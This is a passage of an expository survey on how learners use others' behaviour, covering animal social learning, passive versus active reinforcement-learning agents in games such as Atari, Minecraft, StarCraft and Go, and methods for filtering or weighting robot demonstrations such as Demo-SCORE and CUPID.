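Chen and colleagues predict that a lucky success will harm learning more than an unlucky failure, especially if it comes early. They plan to test this in two studies with 800 people each. In both, some participants will see a poor negotiating style work once and then fail twice. The second study will also vary whether the misleading result comes first or last. The pilots did not measure learning, so it is still unclear whether people overlook luck. Learners can also be right to treat a success as more informative than a failure. For example, if a good message gets a discount 30% of the time and a poor one 10% of the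 time, a success triples the odds that the message was good, while a failure lowers them by only about a fifth.

If the prediction holds, people share a weakness with the outcome filter, which keeps a gamble that won as well as a safe choice. People would still have an advantage when they could watch the gamble again and see it lose.

### Whether animals imitate at all

Richard Sutton, who received the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, thinks AI researchers greatly overestimate imitation. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "there's no basic animal learning process called imitation". He thinks animals learn to predict what will happen and learn by trial and error how to get what they want. Supervised learning requires examples of the right action, and in his view animals don't get any in nature. An infant may want to make the same sound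 as its mother, but nobody shows it which muscles to move.

Drawing on Henrich, Patel objected that people could not survive in the Arctic without copying their elders, because hunting and preparing a seal involves too many steps for anyone to work out alone. Sutton accepted this account of culture but called it "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". Sutton also thinks that what people share with other animals matters more than what sets them apart, and that understanding a squirrel would take researchers almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

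Sutton still puts experience first. In a July 2026 interview published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai (金, 2026, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*), he said that infants set themselves small problems and move on when they stop learning from one. On the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and Javed, his former student, presented their new company, which aims to build machines that learn continuously from their own experience rather than from people.

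Some of the evidence on infants supports Sutton. Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, tested 106 infants four times during their first nine weeks. The infants were just as likely to stick out their tongues when the adult did something else as when the adult stuck out theirs, which challenges psychologists' long-held belief that newborns copy facial gestures. This does not rule out imitation later in the first year, and the lamp experiment shows that infants copy unusual actions by 14 months.

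Chimpanzees also rely mainly on their own experience. In *Testing differential use of payoff-biased social learning strategies in children and chimpanzees*, Vale, Flynn and colleagues (2017) compared 69 chimpanzees with 90 children aged four and five. In the main experiment, participants first learned to exchange one kind of token for a reward. They then watched a group member exchange a different kind, after which both kinds became available. The rewards were one piece of carrot or four pieces of apple for chimpanzees, and plain or sparkly stickers for children.

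The children were most likely to use the demonstrated token when it brought a good reward and their own brought a poor one, which roughly matches Schlag's proportional imitation rule. The evidence for this was modest, since a statistical model that included the rewards predicted the children's choices hardly better than one without them. The chimpanzees were more willing to try something new when their own token had brought a poor reward, but the demonstrator's reward made no difference to their choices.

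van Leeuwen and Call (2016), in *Conservatism and "copy-if-better" in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, found a little more copying with a stricter design. They worked with 12 chimpanzees, one of which served as the demonstrator. The others had learned to exchange one type of token for carrot. They then watched the demonstrator exchange a second type, for carrot in one condition and for banana in the other, while a third type was also available. The observers themselves always received carrot, so they could not discover a better token by trying it.

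The chimpanzees used their familiar token about 60% of the time. When they switched, they preferred the demonstrator's token to the third type only if it had earned banana for the demonstrator. Their first choices after watching showed the same tendency, but it fell just short of statistical significance. Some chimpanzees can apparently take another's payoff into account, although doing so did not help them here, because the token that earned banana for the demonstrator earned only carrot for them.

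Young cleaner fish learn from what happens to others without copying them. Cleaner fish eat parasites off larger fish, called clients, but prefer the clients' protective mucus. A client may swim off or chase a cleaner that eats mucus. Truskanov, Emery and Bshary (2020), in *Juvenile cleaner fish can socially learn the consequences of cheating*, replaced the clients with plastic plates that carried fish flakes and prawn. The fish prefer prawn, but in the first experiment the plate moved away as soon as a fish took any. Ten young fish that watched an adult lose access to the plate this way later ate more flakes than ten that had not.

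In a second experiment, young fish that had watched adults feed from two plates later preferred the one that had stayed in place when the adult took prawn. In a third, adults that Truskanov and colleagues had trained to favour one colour repeatedly chose a plate of that colour, but the young fish didn't pick up the preference. They had learned what happened after an action and ignored a choice that appeared to have no consequences, whereas behaviour cloning would have copied both.

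Even squirrels, the animal Sutton uses as an example, learn from one another. In *Grey Squirrels Show a Feature-Negative Effect Specific to Social Learning* (2010), Hopewell and colleagues let grey squirrels watch another squirrel take a nut from one of two pots. Squirrels that had to choose the other pot to find food learned faster than those that had to choose the same one. Choosing the other pot instead of imitating makes sense when another squirrel has just emptied the first.

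These findings fit Sutton's view that animals mostly learn predictions and consequences, provided that these include consequences for others. The experiments by Schultner and colleagues also support part of his view, since people seem to learn whom to follow through their own rewards. But once they had learned this, they followed or avoided the majority on their first choice between new options, before trying either, which saved them some trial and error.

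Songbirds are the clearest evidence against the claim that no basic imitation process exists. Many species learn their songs from adults. In *The Role of Auditory Feedback in the Control of Vocalization in the White-Crowned Sparrow* (1965), Masakazu Konishi deafened young sparrows after they had heard adult song but before they had begun to sing, and they grew up to sing abnormally. A young sparrow evidently remembers what it has heard and then needs to hear itself practise to reproduce it. This is imitation because the adult's song provides the goal, but the bird has to discover by trial which movements produce the right sounds.

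In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel argues that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other. Evolution produced animals that learn by reinforcement and can imitate selectively, while developers first train a language model purely by imitation and then apply reinforcement learning. Patel concedes that human cultural learning is not the same as predicting the next token.

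The difference is largely in what the learner receives. A sparrow hears a song and has to find the movements that produce it, whereas a language model receives the expert's exact actions, because a written solution consists of the same tokens the model produces. The model can therefore learn to reproduce the solution without ever practising solving the problem.

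## Experiments with game-playing programs: watching versus playing

A learner may fail to pick up a skill by watching, even when it sees the same things as a learner that acts. Richard Held and Alan Hein tested this with kittens in *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963). The kittens lived in the dark except for three hours a day, which they spent in pairs in a lit carousel. One kitten in each pair could walk, and its movement pulled the other around, so both had equivalent visual experience. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a shallow drop under one side and a deep drop under the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, but the passive ones showed no sign of doing so.

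Held and Hein concluded that animals need to move themselves to learn to guide their behaviour by sight. Other researchers had trouble replicating the result, and Richard Walk and colleagues (1988) suspected that the passive kittens had paid less attention. They gave toy racing cars to watch to kittens that could not walk, and those kittens learned to judge depth.

### One agent plays and the other watches

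An experimenter can give two computer programs exactly the same training, which removes the problem of attention. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a machine version of the carousel using a standard set of old Atari video games. Each of their two agents was a neural network that estimated the value of every available action, meaning the total future reward it would lead to. The active agent played the game, usually taking the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. Both agents then trained on the same batches of the active agent's experience, in the same order.

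The passive agent had the same network design and learning algorithm, but its network started from different random values. It played only in tests and did not train on them.

The passive agent generally did much worse than the active one across 57 games, with 200 million steps of training per game. Fujimoto and colleagues had seen the same effect in 2019. Halfway through training, the two agents favoured different actions in more than 75% of situations on average. In about 12 of the games, the passive agent greatly overestimated the value of some actions, and the overestimates grew as training continued.

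The two networks tended to agree on the value of the actions that the active agent usually took, and to differ more on the others. Suppose that a game has 18 actions and the active agent acts at random on 1% of steps. It then takes each action it doesn't favour about once in 1,800 visits to a situation. If the passive network overrates one of those actions, the training data contain little to correct it. But when the passive agent plays, it takes the action with the highest estimate, so it takes the overrated one every time. This can happen if just one of the 17 rarely tried actions is overrated.

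An active agent can also overrate an action, but it then takes that action, gets a poor result and trains on it, whereas the passive agent's poor results never enter its training data.

### What causes the failure

Ostrovski and colleagues considered three possible causes. One was *bootstrapping*, in which the network's training target for an action is the immediate reward plus the network's own estimate of what the next situation is worth. One wrong estimate can therefore spread to others. To test this, they trained the passive agent on targets calculated from the active agent's estimates. The passive agent no longer overestimated values compared with the active one, but its scores improved only a little, and it still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games.

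Another possible cause was the narrow range of actions in the data. When the active agent acted at random more often, the passive agent's scores came much closer to the active agent's. Having the game sometimes repeat the agent's previous action instead of the one it chose made no substantial difference. This made the results noisier but didn't add new kinds of actions to the data. A larger store of past experience mostly delayed the passive agent's decline, and extra training on the same data made the decline worse.

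The last candidate explanation was the way neural networks generalise. When a network learns about one action, it also changes its estimates for similar actions that haven't been tried, and it can change them in the wrong direction. A table with a separate entry for every action in every situation would leave those estimates alone. When the passive agent shared all but the last layer of the active agent's network and trained only its own last layer, it did as well as the active agent. The gap also shrank greatly when the passive network learned to match the active network's estimates for every action, taken or not, but recordings of play don't contain those estimates.

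Ostrovski and colleagues concluded that the main cause is narrow data combined with a network that generalises wrongly from them, and that bootstrapping makes the problem worse.

### A good player that gets worse

In another version of the experiment, the passive agent began as a good player. Ostrovski and colleagues trained one agent normally for a while, then froze it and made an exact copy. The frozen agent kept playing, and the copy trained on its games. At the start, these were on-policy data for the copy, since both agents had the same policy. Yet the copy's scores fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. Each update moved the copy's policy a little further from the frozen agent's, while the data still came from the frozen agent.

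Scores also collapsed without bootstrapping, when the copy learned only to predict the total rewards that followed each recorded action. Its predictions for the recorded games became more accurate while its own play got worse.

In a variant where both agents played, the passive agent trained on a mixture of its own experience and the other agent's. With 10% to 20% of its own data, the gap between the agents became much smaller, and with half it disappeared. The team tested this on only a few games.

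These results are about reinforcement learning from another agent's experience, not imitation. The passive agent picked the action with the highest estimated value, so it needed accurate estimates even for actions that were rare in its training data. Behaviour cloning would have avoided that problem by copying the active agent's usual actions. The passive agent also lacked the usual safeguards of offline RL, such as the conservative value estimates that Kumar and colleagues used.

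### Whether other players' data slow learning

The claim that other players' data make learning slower is easy to confuse with the claim that they limit how good the learner can become. The tandem experiments mostly tested a learner with no experience of its own. In earlier and later experiments, agents learned from human recordings as well as their own play, and the recordings usually made learning faster.

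In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) combined human demonstrations with an agent's own play on 42 Atari games. A person played each game three to twelve times, producing 5,574 to 75,472 recorded steps per game. The agent trained first on these recordings alone, then on both the recordings and its own play, and it never discarded the recordings.

The first stage had the same problem as the passive agent in the tandem experiments, because the recordings contained no evidence about actions the person had not tried. Hester and colleagues added a loss that pushed the estimated value of every other action at least a fixed margin below that of the person's action. This kept the agent from favouring an untried action just because its estimate happened to be high. In tests on two games, the agent started with much lower scores and improved more slowly without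 this loss.

Over its first million steps of play, the agent did better than a similar one without demonstrations in 41 of the 42 games. The agent without demonstrations needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. Demonstrations also helped in games where rewards are very rare, such as Pitfall, where the agent achieved a positive score and no previous learning method had.

Demonstrations can matter even more when a task requires a long sequence of actions before the first reward. In Minecraft, a player collects a log by holding down the attack button in front of a tree for about three seconds. For a program that chooses its action 20 times a second, this takes 60 attack actions in a row. If the program attacks at random half the time, its chance of doing so is

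$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{60} \approx 10^{-18}.$$

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) set their agents the task of making a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft, for which collecting a log is only the first step. They collected about 270,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet and kept about 70,000. They removed footage with logos or other overlays and footage from the wrong version or mode of the game, but did not filter by how well anyone played. The videos did not include the players' key presses, so a second network inferred them after training on about 2,000 hours of play by paid contractors whose key presses were recorded.

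The cloned agent was far less skilled than the contractors. In an hour of play, it made an average of 0.19 crafting tables (an early item needed for most tools), compared with 5.44 for the contractors. It was still a much better starting point for reinforcement learning than random play. An agent that started from scratch earned almost no reward, while one that started from the cloned policy reached a reward of about 13. The reward reached 25 when the team first trained the cloned policy further by imitation on videos of the early game.

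The best agent made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of its ten-minute games, compared with 12% for human players who were trying to make one. It did better than those players at the earlier steps, making an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of games, while they made one in 57%.

Extra cloning on videos of contractors building a simple house increased the number of crafting tables the policy made 213-fold, while extra cloning on the early-game videos increased it only 2.5-fold. But in preliminary tests, the early-game videos gave a better starting point for reinforcement learning. As in the PEAR experiments on language models, the policy that performed best right after cloning was not the best one to train further.

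During reinforcement learning, Baker and colleagues also penalised the agent for moving away from the cloned policy, to stop it from forgetting what it had copied. Without this penalty, it learned to collect logs and make crafting tables but lost later skills before it could use them, and its progress stalled after about 100,000 games.

StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build and command armies, poses a different problem. Every game has a winner, so even poor players get some reward. But a program that has learned to fight with ground units will usually do worse at first if it tries building aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. It may therefore abandon a strategy that would have worked well with practice. Early filtering eliminated a move for the same reason in the bold-move example.

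Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), used recordings of human games to keep such strategies in play. Their program, AlphaStar, began by cloning human players. During reinforcement learning, it paid a penalty for moving away from the cloned policy, and some of the time it received rewards for following a strategy taken from a human game. To see how much each of these helped, the team ran shorter training runs on one map with one pairing of armies. They measured the results in Elo points, a scale on which a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four:

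| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Cloning only | 936 |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving the cloned policy | 1,400 |
| The same, with strategies taken from human games | 1,540 |

Without human games, the program scored below the game's "Very Easy" built-in opponent, which had 418 points. Reinforcement learning added only 84 points to cloning when the program was not penalised for departing from human play, and 464 when it was. Each version had limited training, so a longer run might have narrowed these differences.

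### Whether they set a ceiling

DeepMind's Go programs are the best-known evidence that human examples can limit a learner. The first AlphaGo learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned. Before each move, the program explored many continuations, guided by its network's current estimates. This search usually found a better move than the network would have picked alone. The network then trained to predict both the winner of the game and the moves the search had chosen, which made the next search stronger.

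After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

The older program also had a different network and a different search, so that match alone does not show that human data were the problem. Silver and colleagues therefore trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design on human games. It predicted 54.3% of professional players' moves correctly, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network. It was also the stronger player at first, but the self-taught program overtook it within 24 hours.

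In Go, the benefit from human examples lasted less than a day. Self-play worked without them because every game has a winner, even between two random players, and because the program had the exact rules and could use them to search ahead. Minecraft agents had neither a guaranteed winner to learn from nor exact rules to search with.

The network trained on human games only imitated them, but a program that starts from human games and then plays against itself can become much stronger. AlphaGo Master began by imitating people, continued with the same kind of self-play as AlphaGo Zero, and won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, later beat it by 89 games to 11. Starting from human games may have left AlphaGo Master with a lasting disadvantage, but the match can't establish this because AlphaGo Master also used hand-designed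 inputs and other components that AlphaGo Zero did not.

The other games fit the same pattern. AlphaStar ranked above 84% of human players after cloning alone and above 99.8% after reinforcement learning. In Hester and colleagues' experiments, pure imitation scored below the human player in every Atari game. The agent that also learned from its own play beat the player's best recorded score in 14 of the 42 games, but failed to beat even the player's worst score in 13.

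Hester and colleagues offer a possible reason why pure imitation was weak. In most games, their network could not perfectly predict the person's actions, even in the recordings it had trained on. People may have used information that the agent did not receive.

### Getting more out of fixed recordings

All these programs went beyond their human examples by playing for themselves. The tandem experiments suggested that a learner restricted to recordings would struggle to do the same. Two projects from 2025 had more encouraging results, although both still gave the learner some form of practice.

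In *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained agents on 475,000 recorded Pokémon battles between people. Each player commands a team of creatures whose details are hidden from the opponent, and chance plays a large part. The recordings showed only what a spectator would see, so the team first reconstructed what each player had known at the time.

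The players ranged from casual to expert, so besides plain cloning, the team tried offline RL methods that scored each recorded move by its estimated advantage. One version trained only on moves with a positive advantage. If the estimates were accurate, it should have dropped moves that only an expert could follow up, even from battles the expert won.

The largest agent trained by offline RL on human battles had an estimated 41% to 58% chance of beating a randomly chosen human opponent, depending on the version of the game. The researchers then added battles that their agents had played against each other, often with deliberately unusual teams. The chance rose to between 64% and 80%, and the best agents ranked in the top 10% of active players. The best human players have a chance of between 74% and 90%. The added battles brought the agents' own behaviour into the data, but they also made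 the dataset larger and more varied, so it's hard to tell how much each change helped.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a Minecraft agent that practised in a simulation instead of the real game. Dreamer 4 first used recorded play to train a *world model*, a network that predicts the next video frames from the earlier frames and the player's actions. It then learned to imitate the recorded actions and to predict rewards. Finally, it practised inside the world model. It chose actions, the model predicted what would happen, and training made actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and less likely if they turned out worse.

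Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without playing the real game during training. Obtaining them can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Baker and colleagues' agents had collected diamonds only after about 1.3 million games of real practice. Dreamer 4 also did substantially better than the version of their agent that had learned only from recordings, and it used a hundredth as much data as that version.

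This approach directly addresses the problem in the tandem experiments. If Dreamer 4 overrates an action, it tries that action in the simulation and gets a predicted result, which can correct the error. The recorded players don't have to be good at the task, because even a clumsy player's recording shows what happens when a pickaxe hits stone.

But the correction is only as accurate as the world model, which also learned from fixed recordings. If nobody in the recordings tried a certain action, the model has no data on its result, and the agent may learn to exploit a wrong prediction. Hafner and colleagues reduce this risk by penalising the agent for moving far from the behaviour it copied. Fixed recordings still limit what such an agent can learn, but the limit depends more on how much of the game they show than on how well the recorded people played.

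## Experiments with robots and simulated control: sorting good demonstrations from bad

Robot demonstrations usually come from people who steer a robot's arms by remote control, and some operators are much better at it than others. Even a poor motion can succeed. An operator putting away a spoon may grip it by the edge of the bowl and still get it into the holder, but when the robot copies that grip, the spoon is likely to slip.

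With such data, researchers can test filtering directly by dropping some of the demonstrations, retraining the policy and counting how often the robot completes the task.

### Keeping the best trajectories

The simplest filter ranks trajectories by return and keeps a top share, such as the best 10%. This *percentile filter* improved the policy for Qin and Springenberg's hopping robot, whose recordings included many poor attempts. In their simulated kitchen, every demonstration succeeded, and keeping only a few of them made the policy worse.

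Many robot datasets contain only successes, because operators throw away failed recordings. Every trajectory then has the same return, and a percentile filter has nothing to rank. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* addresses this case with a method called Demo-SCORE, which judges each demonstration by how well the robot itself does in similar situations:

1. Clone all the demonstrations.
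2. Let the robot attempt the task with versions of the policy saved at several points in training, and record which attempts succeed.
3. Train small classifiers on the attempts by earlier versions to predict success from the robot's situation. Keep the classifier that best predicts the results of the last version.
4. Average the classifier's predictions over each demonstration, discard the demonstrations with low averages and train a new policy on the rest.

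One test used a simulated arm that had to place a square nut over a peg. The demonstrations came from a skilled person and from two scripted programs that gripped the nut in different places. All of them succeeded. The robot made 100 attempts at each of four points in training, or as few as 10 in a cheaper version. Average success over six mixtures of demonstrations was:

| Method | Use of the demonstrations | Use of the robot's attempts | 100 attempts | 10 attempts |
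|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | Copies all | None | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Return-conditioned policy | Copies all, labelled as successes | Copies all, labelled by outcome | 87.1% | 81.2% |
| Adding the robot's successes | Copies all | Copies successes | 88.2% | 81.6% |
| Demo-SCORE | Copies those that pass | Trains the classifier | 94.4% | 92.0% |

The return-conditioned policy learned from the same attempts but did worse than Demo-SCORE's filter. Its labels reflected only each trajectory's own outcome, so every demonstration counted as good, including those the robot could not reproduce. Demo-SCORE used the robot's failures to find demonstrations that resembled them. The comparison is therefore better evidence about what to measure than about whether to drop or label bad data.

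Demo-SCORE's success rate fell to 88.5% when its classifier was not checked against a different version of the policy, because the classifier learned peculiarities of one set of attempts.

On a real two-armed robot, Demo-SCORE raised the success rate by 15 to 40 percentage points on four tasks, with 30 trials per result. In the task of picking up a strawberry, it mostly discarded demonstrations that approached from above instead of from the side. In the task of picking up a marker pen, it discarded those that gripped the edge of the cap. On a longer task, filling a cup with jellybeans and delivering it, the robot never succeeded after plain cloning and succeeded 20% of the time after filtering.

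Demo-SCORE is close to the approach suggested by the rally-driver example, since it removes an expert's successful behaviour if the learner fails with it. But the robot has to be able to try the behaviour, and at least some of its attempts must succeed. The method can also discard a strategy that the robot performs badly only because it has seen too few examples of it.

### Judging single steps

A finer filter keeps or drops each action separately, according to its estimated advantage:

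$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the learner takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then follows its own policy $\pi$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return if it follows $\pi$ from $s$ onward. If a robot succeeds 60% of the time from a certain position, but 75% of the time when it first lifts its arm, then lifting the arm has an advantage of 0.15.

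An expert's action can fail this filter even if the expert went on to succeed, as with the rally driver's fast entry into a wet bend. The advantage is hard to estimate from recordings. In *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets*, a network called a critic estimates the return of the recorded action and of four actions sampled from the learner's policy. The recorded action's advantage is its estimated return minus the average estimate for the four sampled actions. A binary filter keeps only the recorded actions with a positive advantage for training the policy.

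The paper tests this on recordings from agents at every stage of training on five simulated control tasks. The noisiest dataset held about 7 million steps, of which only 100,000 came from expert-level policies. Poor behaviour outnumbered expert behaviour by almost 65 to 1. Plain cloning often made no progress even on a dataset with only expert and near-expert behaviour, possibly because it mixed the styles of several policies.

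The filter typically rejected more than half of the recorded actions, and sometimes 90%, because the critic gave them a negative advantage. If it rejects 90% of a batch of 500, the policy learns from only 50 actions, so each update is noisier. Many advantage estimates were also so close to zero that small errors decided whether an action passed.

The remedy for the small batches was to sample actions more often if the critic's latest estimate of their advantage was high. The policy copied only a small part of the data, but the critic still trained on all of it, which was necessary for judging which part to copy. With this sampling, agents matched or beat the best earlier results on benchmark tasks, even at the 65-to-1 ratio.

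### Giving poor data less weight

Developers can weight each action by $e^{\beta A}$ instead of dropping those with a negative advantage. Here $A$ is the action's advantage, and $\beta$ determines how much the advantage matters. If one action has an advantage of 1 and another has −1, the first gets about 2.7 times as much weight when $\beta$ is 0.5, and about 400 times as much when $\beta$ is 3.

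The choice of weights can decide whether training works. *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets* compares nine ways of setting them. The one that scored highest on a simulated two-legged walker (4,509 points) scored lowest on a one-legged hopper (26 points, against 3,622 for the best). For this reason, the paper uses the binary filter in its remaining experiments.

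Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, weighted whole trajectories to train policies that act on a requested return, such as Decision Transformer. Most of the recorded trajectories had low returns, so a strict filter would have left little to train on. Nguyen and colleagues grouped the trajectories by return and sampled more often from the high-return groups, but still sometimes sampled the others.

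Nguyen and colleagues also found that requesting a higher return than any in the data could hurt performance. On a walking task with mostly poor recordings, a simple network's performance collapsed when the requested return was too high, while Decision Transformer's stayed steady. Decision Transformer receives the requested return as a separate input, which it can learn to ignore. When they merged that input with the one describing the situation, its performance also fell at high requested returns.

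Their full method raised scores on simulated walking and running tasks by 18% for the simple network and 8% for Decision Transformer. The 18% gain came from both weighting and training the simple network to respond to unrealistic requests as it would to the best recorded attempts.

### Labelling the robot's own good and bad actions

In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence, a company that develops general-purpose robot models, used labels to train a large robot policy on nearly everything it did. The model, also called π\*0.6, learned from human demonstrations, its own attempts and corrections by operators who took over when it made a mistake.

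A second network predicts how many steps remain until the task is complete, with a large penalty for expected failure. Suppose it predicts 100 steps when the robot starts folding a shirt. If 50 steps later it predicts 30 more, the robot is 20 steps ahead of the estimate, and the actions in between have an advantage of +20. If the robot instead crumples the shirt and the network predicts 90 more, the advantage is −40.

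Each action then gets the label "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether its advantage exceeds a threshold for that task. The policy trains on actions with both labels and receives the positive label when it runs the robot. The operators' corrections always count as positive, which assumes that they correct the robot well.

To see how labelling relates to filtering, write $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the data. The improved policy is

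$$\hat\pi(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s, \text{positive})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, Amin and colleagues' default, this is the share of each action among the positive examples. With unlimited data and a perfect network, cloning only the positive examples would give the same policy. Any benefit from keeping the negative examples must therefore come from how a real network learns from limited data. For instance, a network can still learn how fabric moves from a failed attempt at folding a shirt.

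With a larger $\beta$, the negative examples affect even the ideal policy. If an action makes up 20% of all the data but 30% of the positive examples, the policy picks it 30% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 42% with $\beta = 2$. Amin and colleagues warn that high values can make the robot's movements too aggressive.

The team first trained the policy on demonstrations of each task, then added data from the robot's own attempts. This more than doubled successful completions per hour for making espresso and for folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. In a separate test, the team laid out a T-shirt in a position from which the earlier policy often folded it collar down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, without human corrections, the robot folded it correctly 97% of the time.

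Amin and colleagues also compared advantage labelling with advantage weighting, using the same robot data on T-shirts and shorts. The weighted policy succeeded reasonably often but was much slower. They argue that weighting amounts to a kind of filtered imitation, since it nearly ignores much of the data. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of weighting, because the weighted policy started from a model whose earlier training had not used advantage labels. In the smaller comparison by Yan and colleagues, labelling was not the best for every model.

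The labels also depend on whose progress the second network has learned to predict. At first it learns from human demonstrations, so an action can be labelled good because a person would finish the task quickly after it. As the robot's own attempts are added to the data, the predictions increasingly reflect what the robot can do.

Physical Intelligence went further with its next model. *π0.7* (2026) describes training it heavily on failed demonstrations, successes with many mistakes and recordings from tests of earlier models. Each episode comes with a description, so the model can learn from poor behaviour without imitating it.

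### Estimating each demonstration's influence

A demonstration's quality and its effect on the policy are different things. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate the effect directly, by predicting whether the robot would succeed more often if a demonstration counted for slightly more in training. Retraining the policy once for each demonstration would take far too long, so CUPID makes the estimate from a single trained policy.

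For a demonstration $\xi$ with cloning loss $\ell(\xi)$, the estimated influence is

$$\Psi(\xi) = -\nabla_\theta J(\theta)^{\top} M^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(\xi).$$

The term $\nabla_\theta J(\theta)$ is the policy gradient. The rest of the formula is the change that extra training on $\xi$ would make to the policy. The matrix $M$ accounts for how strongly the whole dataset constrains each change. A demonstration scores well if copying it would move the policy in the same direction as reinforcement learning would.

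The robot makes 25 attempts at a real task or 100 at a simulated one. For each action in those attempts, CUPID estimates how much each demonstration made the policy more likely to choose it. To score each demonstration, CUPID adds these amounts for successful attempts and subtracts them for failures. It then removes the lowest-scoring demonstrations from the training data or adds the highest-scoring ones from a new batch.

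Sorting demonstrations can work even if the robot never succeeds. In one experiment, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin into place, and one third picked it up first. The team then redistributed the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and the retrained policies succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials. Demo-SCORE could not run because its classifier needs both successes and failures.

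In another experiment, the robot had to pull out a book horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. Horizontal pulls were more common in demonstrations with a white background, and the policy learned to pull horizontally whenever the background was white. Filtering the demonstrations with CUPID raised its success rate from 44% to 84%. Demo-SCORE's classifier associated failure with the stacked book, which was present when the robot failed but did not cause the wrong choice of motion.

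Each of these results comes from only 25 trials. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) adds that the team built its own version of Demo-SCORE from the published description, so the original might have performed better.

The team also tested CUPID on RoboMimic, a set of simulated tasks whose demonstrations are labelled by the operator's skill. DemInf, a competing filter, selected the demonstrations with the best skill labels, but policies trained on CUPID's selections did as well or better. A version that combined influence with a measure of quality beat selection by the true skill labels in three of five comparisons, so the most skilled operators did not always provide the most useful demonstrations.

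CUPID used small policies to choose demonstrations, and those demonstrations also improved a large pre-trained robot model. The large model's broad earlier training had therefore not taught it to ignore unreliable strategies.

### What bad examples teach a critic

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic needs bad examples to recognise good behaviour in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*. They used a small set of expert demonstrations and a larger set that also included poor and random behaviour. They used hand-written rules to give each recorded action a short comment on how far the task had progressed, whether the action was good and how the robot should move. They trained a small language model as the critic, to predict the comment from the situation and the action.

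The policy was then trained to clone only the expert demonstrations, with an added penalty. If the critic assigned the expert's comment a lower probability given the policy's action than given the expert's action, the penalty pushed the policy towards an action that fitted the comment better. The poor behaviour could therefore affect the policy only through the critic.

For a task in which a robot arm had to put a lid on a box, Yang and colleagues also trained a critic on expert behaviour alone. They tested both critics with a simple network and with a *diffusion policy*, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from random numbers:

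| Policy | Cloning without a critic | Critic trained on expert data only | Critic trained on good and bad data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 54.8% | 59.2% | 80.4% |
| Diffusion policy | 64.8% | 56.0% | 69.2% |

A critic trained only on good actions has no bad ones to compare them with. Such a critic gave the simple network little benefit and lowered the diffusion policy's success rate compared with using no critic. Chance may account for part of that drop, since success rates had standard deviations of 5 to 9 points across training runs. The simple network's gain of 21 points from adding bad examples is harder to attribute to chance.

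The information in the comments mattered more than the language. When the team randomly shuffled the comments among the recorded actions, the simple network succeeded only 55.6% of the time. Replacing each comment with a single number, which can mark an action as bad but can't show that the arm was too far to the right, gave a success rate of 63.6%. Replacing each comment with a set of categories gave 82.0%, slightly more than full sentences did.

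### When a filter removes variety

A filter can remove useful behaviour along with the errors. In the recycling-bin experiment, DemInf gave the pick-and-place demonstrations lower quality scores because they varied more. It therefore did not reduce the share of sliding demonstrations, and the retrained policy kept sliding the bin. Adding CUPID's own quality measure to the influence score had the same effect, although the measure had helped on RoboMimic.

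How much data a filter can safely remove depends on the task. On RoboMimic's lifting task, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough for the best performance. On the square-nut task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. On a harder two-arm task, a policy trained on less than a third of the data beat a published policy trained on all of it. Agia and colleagues suggest that poor demonstrations do the most harm on complex tasks that require precision.

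CUPID also scores each demonstration separately, so it can't detect when two are nearly identical. It may keep both and drop a third that shows something new. The user must decide in advance how many demonstrations to keep.

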